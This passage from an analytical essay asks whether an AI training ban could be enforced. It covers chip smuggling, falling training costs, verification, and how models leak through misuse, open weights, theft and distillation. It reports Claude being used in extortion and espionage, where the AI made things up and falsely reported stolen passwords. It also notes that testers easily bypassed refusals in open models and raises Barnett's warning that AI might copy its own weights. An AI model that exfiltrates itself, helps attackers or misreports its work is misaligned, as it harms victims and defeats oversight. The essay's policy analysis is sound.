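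The computing is also concentrated in a few countries. Since 2022, 72 per cent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries. The table gives some amounts as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The figures for China and Colossus 2 are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages.

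| Holder or use | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1 to 2.5 million |
| All of China, end of 2025 | about 2 million |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee | about 1.2 million |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 |
| Largest cluster the 2025 draft treaty would leave unmonitored | 16 |

### China

China could clearly carry on if the United States stopped, even though its total computing power is about what Epoch AI estimates for Google DeepMind alone and is split among many companies. A country's share of the world's chips matters mainly in a race. If its rivals have stopped, China needs only enough computing power for its own next model. In theory, Horinger alone could repeat GPT-4's training run in about three days.

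China would find it harder to stay near the frontier if other countries also cut off its supplies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so the 2026 output has the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will ship. Many of Huawei's chips have also relied on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of such parts to run out in 2026.

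Memory is now the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, its main handicap would be the chips themselves, because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and probably will not have its own until after 2030. The software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them, but thinks they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

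These figures show that China is unlikely to overtake America if America keeps developing more capable AI. They give much less reason to think China would stay behind if America stopped, because the chips Huawei makes in 2026 alone would fill almost eleven data centres like Horinger.

### Estimates of chip smuggling

American export controls give the best evidence of how many chips get past an embargo. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

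The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they counted the chips that prosecutors and journalists describe as diverted or missing, which are equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. They lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, they estimated the number of sellers inside China and multiplied it by how much each might sell, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the figure of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

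The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling is detected. The researchers' middle guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from the rate for smuggling. The rough agreement between the two methods is only modest support for their results, because they share some evidence and the second borrows from an earlier model by CNAS (2025), whose median estimate was about 140,000 chips for 2024.

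Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the largest American chip-smuggling indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy chips equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. Very large-scale smuggling is therefore likely, though the total is uncertain.

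An export control can keep a rival behind despite this much smuggling, but a ban on training could fail with much less. Barnett puts a frontier training run at 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so 2 per cent of what smugglers brought into China, about 13,000 H100s, would be enough for a run at the lower end.

### North Korea and criminal groups

North Korea could probably raise the money for those 13,000 chips, which would have cost about $400 million at 2025 prices. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At Horinger's rate of consumption, the chips would need about 27 megawatts. That is about 1 per cent of the North's electricity output, which South Korean estimates put at about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or just under three gigawatts on average.

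Running efficiently for a year, these chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 20 times the number Belfield gives for GPT-4. A renegade state that was good at smuggling could therefore train a fairly strong model. The state would still be behind the American and Chinese leaders, who have far more chips and can run far more experiments.

Getting the chips would be the hardest part for North Korea. Smugglers who supply China serve a large market, where Epoch AI notes that reselling the restricted chips is legal. North Korea has no comparable market, and if China had joined the ban, China would have good reason to police their border. If China had stayed out, the restricting states would have to worry about China itself, which is much more capable than North Korea. North Korea would also need people who know how to train a large model. It has skilled programmers, but few, if any, have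 worked on a frontier model.

Outsiders could probably learn faster than Aum Shinrikyo's biologists did, because AI developers can measure a model's errors throughout training and quickly see whether a change has helped. This makes tacit knowledge a weaker barrier in AI than in biology, though a mistake in a long training run can still waste months.

A criminal group is much less likely to train a frontier model. A rich one might be able to afford the chips, since Aum was supposedly worth more than they would cost. But it would also have to obtain thousands of these scarce chips, house them somewhere with an industrial power supply, and recruit rare specialists, any of whom might inform on it. The most likely exception is a gang sheltered by a government, as Russia has sheltered ransomware gangs, but then the government's resources matter more than the gang's. Criminals also have little reason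 to train a capable model when they might be able to steal or download one.

### The falling cost of a given ability

These estimates assume that a model of a given ability will keep needing as much computing as it does now. But developers keep finding better methods and data. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, for example, is nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several tests. Stanford HAI credits this to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. Matching a larger model on a few tests is easier than matching all of its abilities, but the computing needed for a given ability is clearly falling.

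If the cost of training a system to a given ability falls threefold a year, a $1 billion training run will cost about $12 million after four years, because 3⁴ is 81. The estimates that Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold, and the table adds tenfold as a round number in between.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million | $12 million |
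| Tenfold | $100 million | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Sixtyfold | $17 million | $280,000 | $77 |

Costs could not keep falling at the bottom row's rate for four years, because a billion-dollar model would then cost only $77 to train. Over longer periods, a rate close to the top row's has better support. Karpathy's figures imply that the cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year over roughly seven years, partly because chips became cheaper.

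The current rate is uncertain because the estimates differ so widely. Tenfold a year lies between them and is a reasonable working figure, but it is a guess.

Outsiders need less computing power, and there is also more of it to buy or smuggle. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Small outsiders may gain less from better training methods than large companies do. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important recent methods depends on the scale of training, so a method that saves a lot of computation in a giant data centre may save little on a hundred chips.

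A ban would almost certainly slow the fall in costs, because the companies it would close do much of the research. Scher guesses that if frontier research became a crime, the effort spent on it would drop to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level. Suppose it dropped to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion. If costs would otherwise have fallen threefold a year, the $1 billion run would cost about $640 million after four years instead of $12 million. If they would have fallen tenfold a year, it would cost about $400 million instead of $100,000.

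Losing nine in ten researchers might reduce discoveries by less than nine-tenths, because many researchers now pursue the same ideas. But those who remained would lack the large data centres needed to test their ideas properly. Scher's guess also assumes an international ban with credible punishments. If only the United States stopped, Chinese companies would continue their research and probably publish some of it, and some American researchers might move abroad to join them.

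A ban on training without a ban on research would therefore lose its effect fairly quickly, because the most capable models would stay roughly where they were while the cost of matching them kept falling. Without any ban, outsiders would have to catch up with models that kept improving. For 2030, Belfield projects a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, using chips equivalent to tens of millions of H100s.

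### Finding hidden work

The largest data centres are very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's power and computing capacity partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources. Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

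Research is much easier to hide than large-scale training. Scher cites a study in which Barnett examined the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that developers could have worked out around half of these methods with fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight of these chips cost about $250,000 in 2025, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden group would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, which would make it easier to detect.

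Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban on research. He has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could offer similar rewards, with asylum for the informant's family. A defector exposed the Soviet germ-weapons programme, but only after the treaty banning such weapons had been in force for more than 14 years.

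Inspectors could also interview researchers and visit suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such visits and gives governments no right to refuse them, but no member has ever demanded one. Nobody knows whether a great power would open a secret military site, and Barnett expects governments to resist even when they have nothing to hide.

At declared data centres, inspectors could check whether anyone was using training methods that were unknown before the ban. A hidden group that had discovered such a method might want to use one of these large sites, and inspections would make that risky. These inspections would not help if the group had a large enough data centre of its own, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

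AI could make secret projects much harder to detect. Such a project now needs both chips and experts, and colleagues may notice when an expert stops publishing or changes jobs. If AI systems could do the research, a project would need only chips. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban. He also warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression. Monitoring researchers' computers and giving researchers lie detector tests would be intrusive anywhere, and would give a dictatorship another way to control scientists.

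### The argument of "The Closing Window"

Barnett's paper is about whether governments could still stop AI later if they decided they had to, not whether they should stop it now. Barnett describes 15 developments that could take that option away, in four groups. Governments might lose track of AI chips. Limits on training might stop working because developers need less computing power or learn to train across many small sites. Somebody might train a model too dangerous to exist. Finally, a ban might become politically impossible because societies depend on AI, AI companies have too much influence, or the United States and China are at war.

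The argument depends on how hard these changes would be to reverse. Some are reversible, since a government that refuses inspections this year may accept them next year, and a company can lose influence. Barnett considers five of the 15 developments almost impossible to reverse, all of them involving better methods or dangerous models. Nobody can take away knowledge of a more efficient training method after it has spread. Nor can a government prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, since the developer makes many copies during training. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to monitor very small clusters, because running a finished model takes so few chips. Barnett therefore wants any restriction to begin before such a model exists.

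He does not say when it will be too late, because he thinks nobody knows. Researchers cannot say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. His estimate of how fast computing needs fall ranges from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and limits on training would work for much longer at the low end of that range. He concludes that governments should act early, since they may recognise the point of no return only after passing it.

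But this reasoning would support early action in any year, whether the danger was close or decades away. It is more persuasive for the modest steps he recommends first, such as tracking AI chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These steps would be useful even to a government that never imposed a ban. However, customers who prefer to own their chips would object to his proposal that small buyers mostly rent them.

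Opponents of a ban can also use his evidence. They can argue that if methods spread irreversibly and smugglers can move hundreds of thousands of chips, a ban is already too late and would stop only the states that adopt it. The smuggling figures do not yet support that conclusion for most outsiders, because they cover only chips that went to China, a very large country with its own AI industry. The conclusion would be much stronger if a poor, isolated state were found to have 20,000 chips.

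### The hacker in the basement

Drexler wrote in 1986 that in the long run even a hacker in a basement might be close to a decisive breakthrough in AI without anyone knowing. So far he has been wrong about training. Eight H100 chips would fit in a basement, but they would take about 80 years to repeat the training run behind GPT-4. If the computing needed has fallen by a factor of three each year since 2023, they could now produce an equally capable model in one to two years, but by then it would be far behind the frontier.

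He was closer to the truth about research. A clever hacker with eight chips might well discover a method that the large companies had missed, probably without anyone noticing. But the hacker would need someone else's data centre to test it at full scale. If the hacker published it, a company or government with enough chips could benefit much more from it than the hacker could.

The phrase "in the long run" may still prove right. If today's leading training run costs $500 million and the hacker has $250,000, a threefold yearly fall in training costs would let him match today's best model in about seven years, and a tenfold fall in a little over three. If a ban slowed progress to a tenth of its former pace, he would have to wait about 70 or 33 years. He could get a capable model much sooner by using one that somebody else had already trained.

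## How finished AI systems reach criminals and hostile states

Criminals and hostile states can exploit AI models that others have trained, much as ransomware gangs rent their software and drug traffickers buy their engines. They can misuse a commercial AI service, download an open-weight model, steal the weights of a model that its developer keeps private, or train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. These routes are all forms of leakage, because each starts with a developer who works legally. A ban on development would therefore affect criminals and hostile states too, though some sooner than others.

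### Misusing a commercial service

Anyone with an account can use a commercial model. The company keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious ones and close accounts. The company still makes mistakes, because criminal work often resembles honest work. For example, a thief and a consultant testing a bank's security may ask about the same flaw.

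In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model, Claude, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal sometimes demanded more than $500,000 in ransom. Another criminal sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write it without AI. The ransomware seller is more worrying, since a team of skilled hackers could have robbed the 17 organisations without AI.

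Three months later Anthropic described an operation by a group that it believed the Chinese government sponsored. The group used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though it also made things up and sometimes reported stealing passwords that did not work. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, treats this as the first large espionage campaign that AI conducted almost by itself. The hackers could have used Chinese open-weight models, whose use no American company can monitor. Presumably Claude was enough better to justify the risk of being caught. Anthropic did notice them, and closed their accounts.

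Most of the misuse that companies reported in 2025 was less dramatic. Google found in January that government hackers used its Gemini model mainly for research, translation and help with code. OpenAI said in October that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, and that they mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. The reports from 2026 are more alarming. According to *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a column by a Korean lawyer, Google described in September an intruder who used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Booz Allen notes that a month earlier, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in one Asian country.

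Companies can report only the misuse they notice, and they probably catch careless users more often than careful ones. These reports therefore show that misuse happens but give little idea of how common it is.

A ban on training stronger models would not stop criminals from using AI services, because most proposals would let people keep using existing models. But the services would stop becoming more useful to criminals, and companies could spend years improving the safeguards on models that no longer changed.

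### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest hack in the history of cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance says the thieves prepared for months, held fake job interviews and took over an AI tool. It also says they got in through an engineer's laptop and a weakness in how the exchange approved transactions, and never obtained its private keys.

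People in the industry disagree about how much AI contributed. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, pointed out that the AI tool belonged to Binance. He thought the tool was the only new element and that the thieves could have carried out the other steps without AI.

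Segal has the better argument on the facts Binance has published. In March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, North Korean hackers stole around $600 million from the network behind an online game, reportedly after sending one of its engineers a fake job offer. They may have used AI in ways nobody has discovered, and at least one person thought this likely. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert warns that cryptocurrency is a poor guide to new dangers because it has a long history of theft (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

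A ban on more powerful AI would probably not have prevented the theft, because the company that was robbed already used the tool routinely. The money may matter more, since at 2025 prices $6.3 billion would buy about 200,000 H100 chips, more than 15 times the number needed for a small frontier training run. North Korea would still have to launder the money and find a willing seller.

### Downloading an open-weight model

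Once someone downloads a model, its developer can't monitor their requests or cut off their access. The user can also remove many of the model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past these refusals.

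Hardware limits who can run the largest models privately. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them, which would have cost about $400,000 in 2025. A rich gang could afford that, and the 2025 draft treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. Most users rent time on somebody else's computer. One of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far.

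State hackers have already used open models. In November 2025, Google reported that Russian military hackers had attacked Ukraine with a malicious program that queried Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, while it ran. Open models have improved a great deal since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users.

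*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that it is impossible for now to deny people what AI can teach them, partly because the United States cannot control what foreign developers release. It also reports no sign yet that AI lets a small group threaten a nation's survival. All three writers have worked with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory.

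The American government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), so American developers can still publish their weights. A ban on development would end new releases from every country that joined it, but people would keep the copies they already had.

### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the score of each major open model. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several of the leading open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release.

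Other researchers get similar figures for the lag in general ability. Epoch AI uses its own combined index, and Mozilla compares the length of the tasks models can finish. The lag in hacking ability seems longer. The AI Security Institute measured it on GLM-5.2, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) measured it on the next version, GLM-5.3, in *The Epoch Brief*. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

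| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
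| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers prepare for the public tests. All these figures also leave out the stronger models that developers of closed models have trained but not released.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot is outside American law, and in July 2026 the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. It still chose to limit how much Kimi K3.1 Pro could help hackers. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model's hacking skill came partly from security material in its general training data and partly from security exercises later in training. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights on 4 November.

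Moonshot also tested a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills, which few developers do. The test asked each model to write working attacks on real, recently disclosed software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the uncut version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released one on 81 per cent. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent of tasks, so Moonshot still gave the public a far better hacking tool than its previous model.

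The cuts do even less to stop a criminal who can switch models, because one developer's restraint protects the public only if the other developers show it too. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7 per cent of the same test.

Moonshot does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If American companies stopped improving their models, Moonshot would catch up and then, if it kept its word, stop making its own models better at hacking. But the promise is voluntary, and Moonshot could drop it whenever a competitor pulled ahead.

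### Stealing a model's weights

Stealing a model takes more skill than downloading one, and it is mostly open to governments, dishonest employees and unusually skilled criminals. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. The best-known early leaks took little skill because they came from people who already had access. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had supplied for early testing.

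A company might not notice a theft, and a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it to itself. Barnett thinks the authorities might stop a stolen copy from spreading if only a few people had received it, though they could not easily confirm that they had succeeded. He also warns that future AI systems might copy their own weights to other computers without anyone stealing them.

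A freeze on development would make each existing model worth stealing for longer, because nothing better would replace it. Suppose thieves have a one in ten chance each year of stealing a particular model. Their chance of succeeding within five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. But if they succeeded in the fifth year, they would get a five-year-old model. Without the freeze, they could steal the company's newest model instead.

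### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar ones. Distillation requires some chips, skilled staff and a good model to start from, so it suits a rival AI company much better than a gang. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter chip controls on China, so it has an interest in making the accusation.

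Researchers disagree about how much ability a developer can copy this way. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes small models trained on ChatGPT's answers. People who read the models' answers thought them about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had learned its style and little of its knowledge. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a more successful attempt, in which a fairly strong open model was trained on just 1,000 worked answers from Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the model then outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

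The difference probably comes from the starting model. A thousand good examples can train a capable model to use what it learned in earlier training, but they can't fill large gaps in a weaker model's knowledge. The open models of 2026 are far better starting points than those of 2023, so distillation has probably become more useful.

AI companies can limit how much rivals train their models on the answers of stronger ones by closing accounts that send suspiciously many questions, but they can hardly stop selling answers altogether. If the companies stopped developing stronger models, rivals could keep learning from the existing ones, but they would gain less and less as their own models caught up, because a model has little to learn from one of equal ability.

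### What would happen after a freeze

If the leading closed developers stopped and open developers kept their usual pace, open models should catch up within roughly the present lag of two to six months. Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model on 3 December, came out in early November, so an equally capable model should become available for anyone to download sometime between early January and early May 2027.

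Mozilla's figures allow a rough check. The length of task that closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, which means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^0.8). The task length for open models has been doubling every 3.9 months, so they would need about three months to reach the closed models' current level (0.8 × 3.9).

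Open developers might take much longer to catch up if their progress depends on frontier models, which provide answers for distillation and spare them many failed experiments. Interconnects AI describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed ones keep making new tasks possible. If losing access to new frontier models halved their pace, open developers would need six months to close a three-month gap. Getting past the level at which the frontier was frozen would be harder still, because they would have no more advanced models to learn from.

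This assumes that the open developers are free to continue. If China joined the freeze, Moonshot and DeepSeek would have to stop too, and the best open model would probably remain about as capable as it was when the freeze began.

### Whether leakage counts against a ban

The table shows what outsiders might be able to download a year after a ban, if open models have been three months behind.

| Policy | Best open model a year later |
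|---|---|
| No ban | About equal to the best closed model of nine months from now |
| American ban, Chinese developers continue | At least equal to today's best closed model, perhaps well beyond it |
| Ban that covers every developer | About equal to today's best open model |

A joint ban would clearly leave criminals with weaker models than no ban would. An American ban probably would too, because Chinese developers would have to advance as fast on their own as the whole industry did before the ban to produce equally good models. American researchers who moved to China might help them, but it is hard to see why Chinese companies would advance faster after losing the leading American companies they learn from.

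Leakage therefore weakens the objection to bans in the case of criminals and poorer states. They depend on models that legal developers train, so a gang that cannot train a frontier model gains nothing when the companies that can train one close. The few who ignore a ban in Merkle's argument would have to be developers themselves, and most of them would have to be in China.

Leakage supports the objection in one respect. Closed models now give defenders some time to prepare before criminals can download something similar. The AI Security Institute puts that head start at four to seven months for hacking. If the United States alone stopped, the head start would disappear within months, and each new Chinese open model would then reach defenders and criminals on the same day. The criminals' models might be weaker than without a ban, but nobody else would have better ones.

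Anyone can already download a model that writes working attacks for four out of five of Moonshot's test flaws. A treaty signed tomorrow would not change that, but it could keep a more dangerous model from leaking if nobody had trained that model yet.

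## Whether an imperfect ban is worse than none

Few laws stop everyone, yet Merkle and Reynolds both argued that a ban does no good unless it does. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Merkle wrote with Freitas, points out that governments ban or tightly restrict addictive drugs, plastic explosives and poison gas, though some people get them anyway. Merkle and Freitas recommend better monitoring and defences prepared in advance rather than repeal. They also propose a moratorium or legal ban on the most dangerous molecular manufacturing systems, but some criminals would presumably break it. By 2004, then, Merkle could accept an imperfect ban if it left defenders free to work.

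Merkle might reply that a stolen explosive kills a roomful of people, whereas one dangerous replicator could kill everyone. That is a good reason to fear a single violation more, but a ban could still make a violation less likely.

### Adding up the risks

One way to compare an imperfect ban with no ban is to add two risks under each. The first is the chance that the restricting states cause a catastrophe themselves. The second is the chance that outsiders get the technology, multiplied by the chance that they then cause a catastrophe. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances.

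| Illustrative case | Restricting states cause a catastrophe | Outsiders get the technology | Outsiders who have it cause a catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% + (50% × 10%) = 15% |
| Ban that also slows outsiders | 1% | 20% | 40% | 1% + (20% × 40%) = 9% |
| Ban that does not slow outsiders | 1% | 50% | 40% | 1% + (50% × 40%) = 21% |

Outsiders who develop the technology are four times as dangerous with a ban as without one, because nobody else has the technology or good defences against it. The ban still reduces the total risk if it removes more danger from the restricting states than it adds from outsiders.

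In this example the ban cuts the restricting states' own risk by 9 percentage points. The risk from outsiders is 5 per cent without a ban, so it could rise to almost 14 per cent before the ban did net harm. If outsiders who have the technology cause a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time, the ban only has to reduce their chance of getting it from 50 per cent to below 35 per cent. Even if they were certain to cause a catastrophe once they had it, reducing their chance of getting it to below 14 per cent would be enough.

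The perfection premise is more plausible if the restricting states are completely safe developers. The total risk without a ban is then only 5 per cent, and a ban helps only if it reduces the outsiders' chance of success to below 12.5 per cent. That standard is demanding but well short of perfection. Merkle is right only if the 0.01 per cent who ignore a ban are about as likely to succeed as all the outsiders were before it. This could be true of copying a file, but hardly of training a frontier model.

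The sum is crude. It double-counts cases in which both sides cause a catastrophe, though correcting for this would only reduce the 15 per cent to 14.5 per cent if the two risks are independent. It also leaves out the medicines and other benefits that a ban would prevent, and gives a catastrophe next year the same weight as one in thirty years.

If outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of developing the technology in ten years, they have about a 49 per cent chance in thirty at the same rate (1 − 0.8³). A ban that mainly delays development is therefore worth much more if people use the time to prepare.

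The estimate most in dispute is the rise from 10 to 40 per cent, which depends on how much defence the restricting states lose.

### Active shields

Drexler wanted a head start in building active shields. These would be vast numbers of tiny machines that find and destroy dangerous replicators, like an immune system for the whole living world. The shields would have to recognise and stop every dangerous replicator, because an attacker needs only one that works.

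Joy replied that "nothing could prevent" a shield from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the living world. He also quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke on President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Clarke thought that local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles, and that the research needed for a total defence would produce even worse weapons. An imperfect shield is even less useful against replicators because, unlike missiles, any that get through can multiply.

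Joy does not prove that the disorder is unavoidable. Human immune systems sometimes attack the body, yet people are far better off with one than without. But an immune system's failure kills one person, while a shield's failure could endanger all life. Engineers could test parts of a shield in a sealed laboratory, but they could not fully test it until they switched it on everywhere.

If Joy is right that no shield is worth building, a ban loses its main drawback. Suppose outsiders with the technology then cause a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time, with or without a ban. In the same illustrative sum, the risk without a ban becomes 10% + (50% × 40%) = 30%, while the risk with a ban that does not slow outsiders at all remains 21 per cent. People who think a ban would be disastrous therefore have to believe that defence can work.

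### Freitas on runaway replicators

In 2000 Freitas estimated how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world, and so how long defenders would have to respond. The machines would give off heat as they broke down plants and animals, and faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect. He calculated that a swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. He concluded that careful monitoring could detect every version he examined early enough for defenders to act.

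Reynolds cited this analysis as evidence that grey goo is almost impossible to cause by accident and quite difficult to cause on purpose. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of what a grey goo machine would need to do: move around, protect itself from its surroundings, carry its own blueprints and computers, digest whatever chemicals it found, and build copies of itself. The fabricators in a nanofactory can build, but they stop working if someone removes them from it.

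In Freitas's analysis, the best defence is early warning, which does not require building replicators. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves, but wanted computer simulations to continue. Defenders could then study an attack without creating the means for one, so a restriction this narrow would hinder them little.

But the warning would help only a country that could act on it. According to Freitas, effective countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. A country that had given up molecular manufacturing altogether might detect the swarm's heat but have no way to stop it. Joy did not want such a country to have the countermeasures either. In late 2000 he called Freitas's proposed defence "outlandishly dangerous" and could not imagine anyone deploying it.

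The threat Freitas studied, grey goo, also has little appeal for armies because it would consume the attacker's country too. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought that blackmailers or irresponsible hobbyists were more likely to make it. A government with a secret nanofactory would probably make large numbers of ordinary weapons, which would not warm the planet as multiplying grey goo would.

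### Defence under the germ-weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can give up a weapon without giving up defences against it. Members may not keep germs or toxins in types or amounts that have no justification for protection, medicine or other peaceful purposes, but they may still develop vaccines, treatments and detectors. The US Army set up a medical research institute for infectious diseases at Fort Detrick in Maryland in 1969, the year Nixon ended the offensive programme there. The United States later stockpiled enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population.

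Under a ban on biological weapons, the chance that an outsider who succeeds in building one causes a catastrophe might rise only slightly, rather than from 10 to 40 per cent, because doctors would want vaccines and most other defences anyway to fight the natural diseases that kill people every year.

Under this arrangement, defenders may not know what weapons to prepare for, as Western governments did not when the Soviet programme was secret. They can learn more by studying weapons, but this may bring them close to breaking the ban. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it without live germs. Some arms-control experts thought the work violated the convention. American officials called it defensive, but a government that was cheating could say the same.

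Defence is harder to separate from attack in AI. A vaccine cannot be used to infect a city, but a model that finds security flaws in a computer can help the owner fix them or a thief exploit them. A ban on training better models would deny that help to both, unless the thief was outside the ban and could train his own.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of the world's websites. In August 2026 the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in it during an OpenAI-funded audit. Some weeks later Wiz, a Google-owned security company, independently found the same flaw and a second one, also with the help of AI. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that the flaws had existed for decades and could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

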